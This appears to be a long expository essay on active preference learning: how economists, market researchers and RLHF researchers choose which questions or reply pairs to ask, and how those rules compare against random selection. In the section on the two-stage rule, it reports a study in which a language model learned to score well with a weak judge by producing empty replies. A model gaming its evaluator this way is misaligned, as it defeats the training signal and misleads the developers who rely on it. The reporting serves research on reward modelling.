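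Golovin and colleagues tested uncertainty sampling, but only on 1,000 simulated respondents, who made logistic errors. The goal was to identify which of four economic theories of risky choice a respondent followed. Each question offered a choice between two gambles, each of which could lose $10, win $10 or pay nothing. Uncertainty sampling, generalised binary search and the value of a decision all identified the right theory significantly less often than random questions did. Information gain beat random questions, and EffECXtive, a fast approximation to EC², beat information gain. When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain did slightly better than EffECXtive, and both still beat random questions.

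Uncertainty sampling probably did badly because it favors near-ties. But the success of EffECXtive is only weak evidence about EC² itself. EffECXtive, which approximates EC², scores a question by the expected rise in the sum of the theories' squared probabilities, so a question that leaves those probabilities unchanged scores zero. Every pair in the middle-rank problem would therefore score zero, as it does under the type index.

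They then used EffECXtive to choose 30 questions for each of 11 human subjects, and paid each subject for one choice picked at random. Seven behaved most like people who maximise expected winnings, two fitted prospect theory, which gives losses extra weight, and each of the other two theories fitted one subject. The experiment had no comparison group, so it shows that the method runs in real time but not that it outperforms other methods. Economists have since used the EC² approach in other experiments. *Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)* (2020), for example, applied it to six theories of risky choice.

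Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) began as a 2010 working paper by Stephanie Wang, Michelle Filiba and Colin Camerer. The largest application, *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2019), asked a representative sample of 2,000 American adults ten questions each. Each question offered a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. The learner estimated how much each person disliked risk, how much more a loss mattered to them than an equal gain, and how consistently they chose. It picked questions by information gain about all three.

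Chapman and colleagues departed from a purely greedy sequence by allowing only gambles without losses in the first four questions, so that the learner would measure attitudes to risk before attitudes to losses. They also had to work out every possible path through the ten questions in advance, because the survey platform couldn't choose questions live.

A test of DOSE's question order used data from 120 people who had each answered the same 140 questions in earlier laboratory studies. It compared estimates from the order DOSE chose for each person with estimates from a random order, taking the estimate from all 140 answers as the truth. Twenty questions chosen by DOSE gave estimates about as accurate as 50 random ones. After 20 questions, the estimates of risk and loss aversion were off by about 12% with DOSE and 21–22% with a random order. Consistency was much harder to measure, with errors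 of 63% with DOSE and 94% with a random order.

They also simulated 10,000 respondents and compared DOSE with two standard methods. One was the price list, a table in which people choose between a gamble and a series of rising sure amounts. The other was a single choice from a menu of six gambles. The average errors were:

| Method | Loss aversion | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|
| DOSE, 10 questions | 21% | 21% |
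| DOSE, 20 questions | 15% | 15% |
| Price lists | 36% | 37% |
| Menu of gambles | not measured | 35% |

The simulated respondents made mistakes in exactly the way DOSE assumes, which favored DOSE. But the simulation also favored price lists. In one type, 37% of real survey responses included a choice that was worse whatever happened, compared with 20% of simulated responses.

Surprisingly, about 52% of the adults surveyed were loss tolerant, meaning they counted a loss for less than an equal gain, compared with only 10% of the 369 students in a nearly identical survey. Chapman and colleagues found little sign that people gave misleading answers to influence later questions. In a pilot, they paid 23 people in the ordinary way and 22 under a scheme that removed the incentive to mislead, and the average estimates for the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.40). They also cite a calculation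 that even someone who could foresee every question would earn only 8% more over ten questions.

Chapman and colleagues note that DOSE's rule, information gain, may be less efficient for telling theories apart than for measuring parameters, and that Imai and Camerer used EC² to compare theories instead. In *Estimating Time Preferences from Budget Set Choices Using Optimal Adaptive Design* (2016), Imai and Camerer asked people to divide money between an earlier and a later date, and chose each question based on the previous answers.

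Marshall Drake, Fernando Payró (also a co-author of *Modeling the Modeler*), Neil Thakral and Linh Tô developed the Bayesian Adaptive Choice Experiment (BACE), which chooses each menu by information gain. According to Drake's *Research and Software*, its estimates converge significantly faster than with randomly generated menus, and at the highest possible rate when preferences are deterministic. But with deterministic preferences, information gain and uncertainty sampling over the posterior lead to the same questions, so the second result supports both rules equally.

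BACE also corrects a bias in estimates of average preferences that arises when researchers pool answers from people who differ in how consistently they choose. IAB's *Wage Differentials and the Price of Workplace Flexibility* describes using BACE to measure how much individual workers would pay for flexible working. *Research and Software* reports that the amounts varied little between low and high earners. This finding does not show how BACE compares with other methods.

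**Adaptive conjoint analysis.** Market researchers use conjoint analysis to estimate, from a customer's choices between whole products, how much each feature is worth to that customer. Polyhedral methods choose questions that quickly shrink the identified set of feature weights. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) similarly chooses pairs of gambles that split the identified set of utility functions.

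Such methods are fragile if one wrong answer can permanently rule out the true weights, because every later question then explores the wrong region. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) report that polyhedral questions had improved accuracy only when people made few errors. Their paper, *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, replaces the hard cuts with probabilities that allow for mistakes. *Ellipsoidal Methods* extends this approach by approximating the learner's beliefs with a bell curve, and reports better results in numerical experiments even when errors are common.

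Most of the evidence from real customers comes from comparing adaptive surveys with conventional ones. Sawtooth Software's *Adaptive choice based conjoint (ACBC)* summarises a review of trials covering products from fast food to houses. The adaptive surveys took longer, but people found them more engaging, and in most of the studies they predicted held-out choices and real purchases better. Sawtooth sells software for adaptive surveys, and the comparison was with conventional conjoint questions, not uncertainty sampling.

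## Should only what a question could reveal count?

A question's expected identification value depends only on what the answers would reveal, so it doesn't account for the extra time that adaptive surveys can take to answer. Payró and Piermont defend this restriction as a requirement of rational design. But each of their principles excludes something a learner might reasonably care about, and the theorem assumes that the learner can run an experiment for every way of dividing the utility functions.

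### Effort

Experiments A and B have equal value under Structural Invariance, but the respondent has to answer different kinds of questions in each. Experiment B starts with a plain choice between a, b and c. Experiment A ends with the question of whether a 60–40 gamble between b and c is better than a 40–60 one.

The usual reply is that effort matters but isn't information, so the learner should score what a question reveals and then subtract a penalty for asking it. Bıyık and colleagues' learner asks the question whose information gain minus penalty is highest. The penalty can reflect how long an answer takes, how many similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the question is to interpret. The learner stops when even the best question scores below zero.

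A proof shows that a learner should stop when no single question is worth the effort of asking. Answers about the same utility function overlap, so a series of questions never provides more information than the total its questions would provide separately. If no single question is worth the effort, no series is either. The proof doesn't cover a learner that counts only information about a type. Such a learner would stop before asking anything in the middle-rank problem. A learner could also stop too early if questions took less effort with practice.

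Subtracting effort from information requires a rate for converting one into the other. Suppose one kind of question provides 0.5 bits in 10 seconds, another provides 0.8 bits in 40 seconds, and no answer repeats information from another. In 400 seconds, a learner gets 20 bits from the quick questions or 8 bits from the slow ones. But if it deducts 0.005 bits per second, it will choose the slow questions, which score 0.6 against 0.45 for the quick ones. The right rate is the information a second would provide in its best use, here 0.05 bits. The rule of Golovin and colleagues avoids the problem by dividing by effort instead of subtracting it. The rate is easier to set for a learner with a decision index, because the index already measures information in the units of the learner's payoff.

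### Difficulty that changes the answers

Subtracting a penalty for effort from a question's score works as long as effort doesn't affect the answers. But hard questions usually produce more mistakes, and when they do, a separate deduction corrects the score poorly.

If the user of the robot that has to learn a preferred speed never made mistakes, a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second would divide the possible preferred speeds into the same two sets as a choice between 2 and 8. Each question would then be worth one bit. Under Bradley–Terry, the first provides 0.007 bits and the second 0.76. A learner that started from the error-free score would have to subtract 0.99 bits for the first question and 0.24 for the second.

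Those deductions would also have to change as the robot learns. Once it knows that the ideal speed is between 4 and 6, the choice between 2 and 8 still splits the range in half, but both speeds are now known to be far from the ideal, and the user finds it harder to say which is worse. The answer provides only 0.19 bits, so the deduction would have to rise to 0.81.

The mistakes therefore belong in the learner's model of the respondent, where information gain accounts for them. Structural Invariance then no longer applies to these two questions, because the learner would draw different inferences from their answers. Only the effort itself is left to subtract. Bıyık and colleagues mention that a designer who wants especially easy questions could give extra weight to the respondent's own uncertainty. With weight w, the score can be rearranged as

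H(q) − w E[H(q | u)] = gain − (w − 1) E[H(q | u)]

so the extra weight is just another cost, proportional to how unsure the respondent would be.

The simulated users gave far fewer wrong answers to questions chosen by information gain than to those chosen by volume removal, especially early on, and slightly fewer than to random questions. Fifteen people then tried two simulated tasks, answering 15 questions from each method in a mixed order. They also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from the information gain questions.

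Mistakes also undermine Translation Invariance, the axiom that a question keeps its value when every option is mixed with the same gamble. Suppose a learner thinks the respondent is equally likely to prefer a to b or b to a, with a utility gap of 2 either way. Asking directly provides 0.47 bits. Replacing each option with a 50/50 gamble between it and c halves the gap, so the respondent picks the better option 73% of the time instead of 88%, and the answer provides only 0.16 bits. If a and b made up only 1% of their gambles, the answer would be close to a coin toss, but under the axiom the question would still be worth as much as the direct one.

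### Preferences that depend on the question

All of this assumes that the respondent has a utility function before anyone asks about it. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews evidence that people often put their preferences together while they answer. In one experiment with Sarah Lichtenstein, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, people considered two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

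- The safer bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- The riskier bet gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. When they later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the riskier one higher about 88% of the time. Even among people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one.

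A learner could ask a person to price two bets and record only which price is higher. In standard theory, this identifies the same set of utility functions as asking which bet the person would choose, so Structural Invariance gives the two questions equal value. But most people who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the other one, so the learner would draw opposite conclusions from their two answers.

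The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate the effect by controlling for 13 possible flaws in the experiments, but it persisted. According to Slovic, later researchers eliminated it only in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Random error doesn't explain the pattern, because it would not so consistently lead people to put a higher price on the bet with the bigger prize. In another experiment, only 10% of the reversals came from circular preferences. The rest came from the difference between choosing and pricing, mostly because people overpriced the riskier bet.

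A defender of the principle can reply that the learner described its respondents too simply. If a type specifies both what someone would choose and what price they would ask, the two questions identify different sets and need not have equal value. But this reply is always available. A learner that gave every wording its own types would never find two wordings equivalent, and Structural Invariance would hardly constrain it. I think the principle is still useful as a discipline: a learner should value two questions differently only if there is a difference in the answers or in the resources they require.

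A question can also change what the respondent wants. In experiments by Simon (2008), making a decision shifted people's preferences, but the shift faded within a week, and in a second experiment within 15 minutes. This suggests little lasting effect, but someone comparing chatbot replies may answer many questions in 15 minutes, so one question could influence the next few answers. A penalty set for each question separately can't account for this, because the harm depends on what the learner asks next.

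Some respondents may have no preference to find. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual models of noisy choice cannot distinguish a weak preference from an answer given only because the task required one. In their analysis of two data sets of human ratings, leaving out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They propose, among other checks, asking the same question again in a later session.

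A learner that assumes everyone has firm preferences assigns no value to repeating a question. Suppose instead that half of all respondents have a firm preference about a pair and half answer at random. The first answer reveals nothing about which group someone belongs to, but the second provides 0.31 bits about it, because a changed answer shows that the person was guessing. The learner assigns value to the repeat once its model includes guessing, so the more detailed model is worth using here.

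### Payment

How an experimenter pays subjects can change their answers even when the menus stay the same. An overview from Ohio State University gives the example of a risk-averse person who chooses several times between a safe treasury bill and a risky stock. That person may still pick the stock every time, because a portfolio of stocks can be quite safe.

Suppose each bill pays $4 and each stock pays $10 or nothing with equal probability, independently of the others. The respondent's utility is the square root of the total payment. In a single choice, the bill has an expected utility of 2 and the stock 1.58, so the respondent takes the bill. If the experimenter pays for all ten choices, ten bills have an expected utility of 6.32 and ten stocks 6.97, so the respondent picks the stock every time. A learner that analysed each answer separately would conclude that this person doesn't mind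 risk.

Healy, Azrieli and Chambers prove in *Incentives in Experiments* that if one assumes only that people never choose dominated gambles, paying for one randomly chosen decision is essentially the only scheme that rewards honest answers. Paying for every decision instead requires that a person's favourites from the separate menus also make the best bundle, and the stock buyer's do not.

This objection is a less serious problem for Structural Invariance than the one about pricing. When the experimenter pays for every choice, the respondent is choosing a portfolio, so the learner has written down the wrong menu. Once the learner uses the right menu, the two payment schemes identify different sets. The money paid out is an ordinary cost that the learner can subtract.

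### Wanting a guarantee

Identification Separability excludes the cautious learner from earlier, which judges a question by its worst answer. Suppose the four cells in Experiments C and D are equally likely, so that seeing the exact choice is worth two bits and seeing only which half it came from is worth one:

| View | Average value (bits) | Value of the worst answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| C, exact choice | 2 | 2 |
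| C, half only | 1 | 1 |
| D, first half in detail | 1.5 | 1 |
| D, second half in detail | 1.5 | 1 |

Experiments C and D both yield 1.5 bits on average over the coin toss between the two views. The worst answer yields 1.5 bits in C but 1 bit in D, so a learner that maximizes the number of bits it is guaranteed chooses C.

Wanting a guarantee is not obviously irrational. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, consider software that recommends a product while knowing only that the user's utility function lies in some set W. The maximum regret of recommending x is

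max [u(x′) − u(x)]

over all utility functions u in W and all available options x′. This is the most the user could lose if an adversary chose their utility function from W. The software recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret.

They argue that reasonable priors over utility functions are hard to construct, and that a recommendation that does well on average is little consolation to a user for whom it turns out badly. They report that some procurement clients wanted a guaranteed limit on how much more they could have saved. They also acknowledge that adding an irrelevant third option can change how the criterion ranks two others, and that many consider the criterion too cautious.

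Regret also favours C. Suppose each of the four cells corresponds to a different favourite among four products, and the user values the favourite at 1 and the others at 0. Knowing the exact cell reduces the maximum regret to 0, while knowing only which half the cell is in leaves it at 1. After the worst answer, the average maximum regret is ½ in C and 1 in D.

Payró and Piermont's consequentialist reply is that C and D treat every respondent alike. The respondent's preferences exist before the coin is tossed, and if an adversary has to choose a utility function before the toss, both experiments are worth 1.5 bits on average whatever it chooses. To prefer C, the learner has to imagine an adversary who waits for the coin to land and then picks a utility function from the half that the learner won't see in detail.

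A learner could instead apply the worst case to the coin as well. Both experiments then guarantee one bit, so the learner no longer prefers C. This learner always satisfies Separability, since the two sides of the axiom contain the same possible answers, but it violates the expected-utility axiom because it places no value on an even chance of learning more.

The preference for C can reverse when one coin toss covers many respondents. With 100 people spread evenly over the four cells, C provides either 200 or 100 bits in total, depending on the toss, while D provides 150 either way. D is therefore the better choice if the goal is a guaranteed total.

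The case for guarantees is stronger for the final recommendation than for the choice of questions, and experiments by Boutilier and colleagues support this. Their strategy with the best theoretical guarantee asks about whichever utility has the widest range of possible values and cuts that range in half. Another strategy concentrates on the option the software would currently recommend and the one the adversary would use against it. One of the two answers may leave the regret unchanged, so the question can be worth nothing when judged by its worst answer. Yet in a simulated car-rental problem with 150 unknown utilities, this strategy reduced the average maximum regret from 18% of the best option's value to under 2% in 80 questions. The strategy with the better guarantee did much worse, partly because it asked about cars that didn't exist.

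They also tested a rule that averages the reduction in regret over the answers "yes" and "no". For questions of this kind, the average has the additive form that Payró and Piermont derive for a learner without a prior, where ν(W) is half the reduction in regret from learning W. A learner can therefore require a guarantee for its recommendation and still choose questions in a way that satisfies Separability.

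### Unwelcome knowledge

Except where privacy matters, Information Monotonicity seems hard to dispute, because a learner can always ignore what it doesn't need. Stored answers can leak, or someone can use them for another purpose. Kumar gives privacy as a reason for leaving some preferences undisclosed, and cites the European Union's data protection rules, which limit personal data to what its purpose requires. A learner that wants to know only whether a is the respondent's favourite may therefore prefer not to see which of the other options they chose, and this preference violates the axiom.

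Most of the theorem survives without it. Payró and Piermont's proof uses Information Monotonicity only to show that further information never hurts on average. The other axioms still produce a score that adds up over the answers, but the index can now give some information a negative value. For example, a learner could value each bit about whether a is best at 1 and charge itself k for each bit about anything else. With the earlier probabilities, in which a had a 70% chance of being the favourite, the scores are:

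| Question | Score | With k = 1 | With k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b or c? | −1.000k | −1.00 | −3.00 |
| a or b? | 0.616 − 0.195k | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| a, b or c? | 0.881 − 0.300k | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| a, b or c? (learner sees only whether it was a) | 0.881 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The restricted view is best whenever privacy loss is penalized. If the learner can't restrict its view, the full menu is better than "a or b?" until k reaches about 2.5.

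The index can therefore include privacy harm, which depends on what the learner finds out, but not effort, because two questions can reveal the same thing and take different amounts of work.

### A pool with only pairs in it

The main theorem assumes a rich set of experiments. A pool of pairs written by a language model is much more limited, so the axioms imply far less when applied to it.

A pair has only two cells, which the learner can either distinguish or merge. That is too few for Identification Separability to apply, since it concerns recombining detailed and coarse views of different parts of a menu. Structural Invariance doesn't help either if every ranking is possible, because no two pairs then identify the same sets. Information Monotonicity requires only that no question score below zero.

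Whatever non-negative scores the pairs have, some index therefore reproduces them. One such index assigns ν as half the pair's score for each of its two answers, zero for learning nothing, and the highest score of any pair for every other set. Even a learner that ranked pairs alphabetically would satisfy all the axioms.

A learner can still use the formula with any pool, but the argument that a rational learner must have an index fails. Considering whole plans of questions partly restores the argument. Asking about all three pairs of a, b and c reveals the full ranking, and the learner can record the answers as coarsely as it likes, so every division of the six rankings is available. For sixteen replies, a plan like this could take 120 comparisons per prompt, but nobody has to carry it out. The learner only needs to consider how much it would value the result, and can then apply the same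 index to the pairs it has. The argument is weaker when respondents make mistakes, because no finite plan then reveals the ranking for certain.

### Pairs as training material

In AI training, a pair has a second use that the theory leaves out, because the developer trains a model on the text of the two replies as well as on the answer. Suppose the replies in one pair have utilities of 9 and 8, and those in another have utilities of 2 and 1. Bradley–Terry predicts the same answers for both pairs, and the learner might learn equally much about the respondent from either. But some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly to favour the chosen reply over the rejected one. With these methods, only the first pair gives the model a good reply to imitate.

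A question's score should include only the training benefit of asking it, which is the improvement over training with the label the learner would have predicted. Adding the full training benefit would count too much, because the developer already has the text and can train on it without asking anyone. If the learner can predict the answer with 99% confidence, it can label the pair itself.

That improvement can still depend on the content. An ideal learner would apply what it learned about the respondent to every possible reply, and its index could give more weight to the kinds of reply the language model is likely to write. A neural network may generalise much less well from its training pairs, and two answers that should support the same conclusions can then produce different models. A developer can find out how much this matters only by training on both selections and comparing the results.

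## Measured results in reward modelling

When uncertainty sampling and information gain both average over a posterior, they differ only in that information gain subtracts the uncertainty that comes from the respondent. Testing whether this subtraction helps requires running both rules and random selection on the same pool with the same reward model. Few experiments on language models do this. Most compare a single rule with random selection, and some of the rules labelled uncertainty-based are neither uncertainty sampling nor information gain.

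### Early results

The first evidence, from Christiano and colleagues' clips of robots and games, was mixed. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* reports that choosing clips by an ensemble's disagreement made learning more efficient in about three-quarters of their tasks. In that paper, Gleave and Irving tried the idea on text, using 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts that people had already compared. At each step the learner drew 16 pairs at random and asked about the one with the highest score, until it had 4,096 answers. The three scores tested were least confidence, the variance of the ensemble's predictions, and Thompson sampling, which picks one model from the ensemble at random and takes the item to which that model gives the highest reward. None of the three predicted held-out choices significantly better than random selection. The experiment thus compared uncertainty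 sampling with a close relative of information gain and found neither clearly better.

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) used the same Reddit data, with an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model of seven billion parameters. Information gain again did no better than random selection on the Reddit posts, but it did help on news articles, which the training pool did not contain. Repeated prompts were part of the problem. The learner chose each batch before seeing any of its answers, and only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct.

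The paper's own method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for prompts unlike those the learner has already picked. It needed 33% fewer answers than random selection on the Reddit posts and 68% fewer on the news articles. The reduction on Reddit stayed at 31–33% with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

Although the bonus depends only on the prompt, it can be understood as a correction for overlapping answers that takes little computing. Calculating the overlap for every possible batch would take far too much.

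### Entropy against information gain

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) reports the broadest comparison of rules for choosing questions to train reward models. It tests eight rules, including random selection, predictive entropy and three forms of information gain. One of these three, BatchBALD, uses a sample of models to estimate the information gain from a whole batch of questions. The other two are D-optimal designs applied to the last layer of the reward model, and one of them also counts the information from earlier answers. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that other rules built on the Fisher information matrix also approximate information gain, or a version of it aimed at predictions.

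The prompts came from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, and three language models of two to eight billion parameters generated the replies. In each round the learner selected 125 to 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates, which covered 500 prompts. Larger reward models supplied the preference labels in place of people. Shen and colleagues measured how well the learner's reward model ranked 500 replies to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was.

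Both D-optimal designs learned faster than the other six rules and varied less between runs, on both data sets and with all three language models. BatchBALD did worse, although it is also based on information gain. Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because it needs a prior on every layer of the network, whereas the D-optimal designs treat the earlier layers as fixed. The choice of approximation can therefore matter as much as the decision to use information gain.

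When the learner could also compare replies to different prompts, every rule improved, and the entropy rule improved most. This is probably because two replies to the same prompt with nearly equal scores are often near-copies, while replies to different prompts can have equal scores and still differ in many features, so the learner gets more information from the answer.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest measurements. Its experiment used a pool of 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two language models. The learner had 32 to 512 human answers and chose another 256 to 1,024 pairs for a language model to judge. The paper repeats this experiment for 17 judges, 15 combinations of budgets and 15 random splits of the data.

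Their main measure was regret. A reward model implies a policy, which is a rule for how often the language model should give each possible reply, and the regret is how much that policy loses compared with one based on a much larger set of human answers. The averages were:

| How the learner chose pairs for the judge | Regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| No new answers of any kind | 8.86 | 57.82% |
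| None (new human answers only) | 18.25 | 56.84% |
| Predictive entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| D-optimal, counting earlier answers | 2.46 | 58.19% |
| Nuisance-adjusted design | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Selecting questions by entropy did much worse than selecting them at random, and worse than collecting no new data. D-optimal design had half the regret of random selection but predicted people's choices no better. The last row shows Du and colleagues' method, which accounts for the judge's bias.

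Entropy sampling probably fails partly because of the model's form. When scores are weighted sums of features, a near-tie is a pair whose feature differences nearly cancel out under the current weights. It would still be a near-tie if all the weights doubled, so the answer gives almost no information about how large the weights are. Their overall size doesn't affect which reply the model predicts someone will prefer, but it does affect the policy, which favours the best reply more strongly when the gaps in reward are larger.

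These were very simple reward models. Du and colleagues reduced each comparison to two numbers describing human preferences and two describing the judge's bias, and every model correctly predicted fewer than 60% of human choices. The rules might rank differently with a full-sized reward model. Still, the result fits the other direct comparisons. Zhao and Jun found that uncertainty sampling was slow to start, and Zhou and Biyik found that entropy was the weakest of their three active rules.

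Recent evidence from outside preference learning points the other way. *probly* (2026), a work on machine learning with uncertainty estimates, compared total uncertainty, which includes noise in the labels, with the part that comes only from not knowing the right model. Total uncertainty did consistently better on tabular data and at least as well on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. On the tabular data, no method beat a single ordinary model using margin sampling, and most did not beat the same model using random selection.

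Labels in such data sets usually have a right answer. People nearly always label a photograph of a cat "cat", so there is little noise to subtract, and subtracting a poor estimate of it can do more harm than good. Two people comparing the same pair of summaries disagree much more often. The results in *probly* are a good reason to doubt that estimates of model uncertainty are accurate, but a weak reason to use entropy to choose preference questions.

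### Tests against random selection only

Several well-known results do not show which of the two rules is better. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2025) matched the usual results of direct preference optimisation (DPO) with about half the human answers. DPO is the best-known method that skips the reward model. The result shows that many of the answers were unnecessary, but the baseline was DPO with ordinary data collection, so the study did not test one rule against the other.

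Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, compared their rule for choosing pairs of replies with random selection. The rule uses a Laplace approximation to the posterior over the reward model's last layer, which has about 512 parameters. The learner draws one reward function from this posterior and takes the reply that function scores highest. It chooses the second reply for both its strength and the uncertainty of its comparison with the first, with a setting α controlling the balance.

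With 1,400 answers, the reward model predicted 59.7% of test choices at the best α, against 56.1% for random pairs, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 answers, it predicted 63.5%, against 54.9% for random pairs. All five values of α beat random pairs at both budgets, so the advantage doesn't depend on picking the best one afterwards. But the larger experiment was run only once, and random pairs scored lower in it than in the smaller experiment, despite more than twice as many answers. The language model had only 70 million parameters, and another reward model gave the answers.

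*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested a two-stage rule for choosing preference pairs during DPO. The learner first keeps the prompts for which the language model's replies have the highest entropy, then takes the pairs from those prompts with the largest predicted gap in reward. Neither stage is uncertainty sampling as defined here, because the first measures uncertainty about what the language model will write, not what the respondent will answer, and the second selects the pairs whose answers are easiest to predict.

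The name of such a rule doesn't reliably show how it chooses pairs. *CoAct* (2026) lists a similar two-stage baseline and credits it to the same 2024 work by William Muldrew and colleagues, but describes the second stage as keeping the pairs with the lowest certainty. That would be uncertainty sampling within a shortlist, and it would choose nearly the opposite pairs.

Oh and colleagues trained models of up to seven billion parameters, with several reward models and language models as judges. They measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's replies to those of the model it started from, and how its accuracy changed on seven standard benchmarks. These are the averages over three runs for harmlessness training with their weakest judge, DeBERTa, and with GPT-5-mini:

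| Judge | Language model | Win rate, random | Win rate, two-stage | Change in accuracy, random (points) | Change in accuracy, two-stage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Llama 3B | 74% | 97% | −11.5 | −0.9 |
| DeBERTa | Qwen 1.7B | 98% | 97% | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| DeBERTa | Gemma 2B | 79% | 97% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama 3B | 86% | 79% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen 1.7B | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
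| GPT-5-mini | Gemma 2B | 69% | 65% | +0.3 | +0.8 |

With GPT-5-mini as judge, random selection had the higher win rate for all three models, though the two-stage rule had slightly better benchmark accuracy. With a third judge, the strong reward model Skywork, the two rules' win rates were within five points of each other. The two-stage rule took 181 seconds per cycle of asking and training, about 20 times the 9 seconds random selection took. The extra time matters less when people give the answers, since three minutes of computing can be cheaper than a few human judgements, but only if the two-stage rule needs fewer judgements than random selection.

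The rule's clearest benefit was preventing collapse, in which the language model learns to score well with a weak judge by giving useless replies. In one case, Gemma's average reply shrank from 206 characters to zero. All 16 sampled replies were empty, yet the judge preferred them more than 70% of the time. Oh and colleagues say that protection against collapse was mostly limited to Gemma and never meaningfully raised the win rate. But their results for Llama with DeBERTa look much the same as Gemma's, and both show large gains. With three runs each, one or two collapses under random selection are enough to produce gains of that size.

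### When the chosen pairs are also the training data

The largest of these experiments shows how much the purpose of the data matters. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models of 0.5 to 671 billion parameters reply to about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, a rule chose two of the 30 replies and a large language model judged which was better. They used each resulting data set both to train a reward model and to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter language model by DPO.

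InfoMax was the rule based most purely on uncertainty. It picks the pair with the widest confidence interval for the respondent's choice probability. If the predicted gap in reward is 0, give or take 1, that probability is between 27% and 73%, an interval of 46 percentage points. If the gap is 3, give or take 1, the interval is only 10 points wide, and if the pair is known to be tied, it has no width. InfoMax therefore avoids known ties, as information gain does. Predictive entropy does not avoid them, but Melikidze and colleagues did not test it.

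The table gives the improvement over the starting model on the reward benchmark RewardBench 2 and on the average of four tests of the fine-tuned model:

| Rule | Pair it chooses | Replies judged per prompt | Reward model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two replies | 2 | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| InfoMax | Widest interval | 2 | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two replies that might be best | 2 | +0.224 | +0.023 |
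| DRTS | One that might be best, one that might be worst | 2 | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap | 2 | +0.339 | +0.120 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst after judging all replies | 30 | +0.318 | +0.111 |
| DeltaQwen | A large model's reply over a small model's | 0 | +0.100 | +0.137 |

InfoMax scored 0.019 higher than random selection for the reward model, just below the 0.02 difference that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. For the fine-tuned model it scored 0.030 lower, which exceeds their threshold of 0.008. DRTS and DeltaUCB, the two rules they designed to find large gaps in quality, scored higher than InfoMax and random selection on both measures.

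Only the advantage in fine-tuning held up when the experiment was repeated over five runs with different random seeds. For the reward model, DRTS and DeltaUCB averaged +0.277 and +0.282, about the same as the single random-selection run in the table. DeltaUCB's +0.339 is five standard deviations above its average, so it is not typical of the rule. For the fine-tuned model, DRTS and DeltaUCB averaged +0.114 and +0.101, more than double the figure for random selection.

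DeltaQwen had the highest fine-tuning score without asking any questions. It assumes that a 32-billion-parameter model writes better replies than a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same family. Much of a pair's usefulness for DPO must therefore come from the two texts rather than from learning which one the respondent prefers. DeltaQwen was by far the worst rule in the table for training the reward model, which has to learn the judge's preferences.

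InfoMax's poor fine-tuning result is weak evidence against scoring questions by what they reveal, because its pairs were about as good as random ones for learning the judge's preferences, but worse as examples of good and bad writing. Results also depended on the training method. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, DeltaQwen's advantage disappeared and random selection did much better than it had with DPO, though only with large data sets.

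The studies that introduced these rules used quite different comparisons:

| Study | Uncertainty sampling | Information gain or a close relative | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Least confidence | Ensemble variance | People |
| Shen and colleagues | Predictive entropy | D-optimal, BatchBALD | Reward models |
| Du and colleagues | Predictive entropy | D-optimal | People and language models |
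| Melo and colleagues | Not in the main comparison | Information gain, BAL-PM | People |
| Cercola and colleagues | None | Variance, as part of a mixture | Reward model |
| Melikidze and colleagues | None | InfoMax | Language model |
| Oh and colleagues | None | None | Reward models and language models |

All seven studies also tested random selection. Only those in the first three rows compared the two kinds of rule with each other. Gleave and Irving found no difference, and information gain did better in the other two.

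### Uncertainty estimates that miss the errors

Selecting questions by information gain depends on how well the learner estimates its own uncertainty. Gleave and Irving tested these estimates by training a reward model on all the human answers and using it to generate simulated answers, so that they knew the exact probability of each one. They compared how much the ensemble's members disagreed about each pair with the size of the ensemble's error. The rank correlation was at most 0.36, where 1 would mean that disagreement and error ranked the pairs in the same order. Larger ensembles and larger models helped only modestly.

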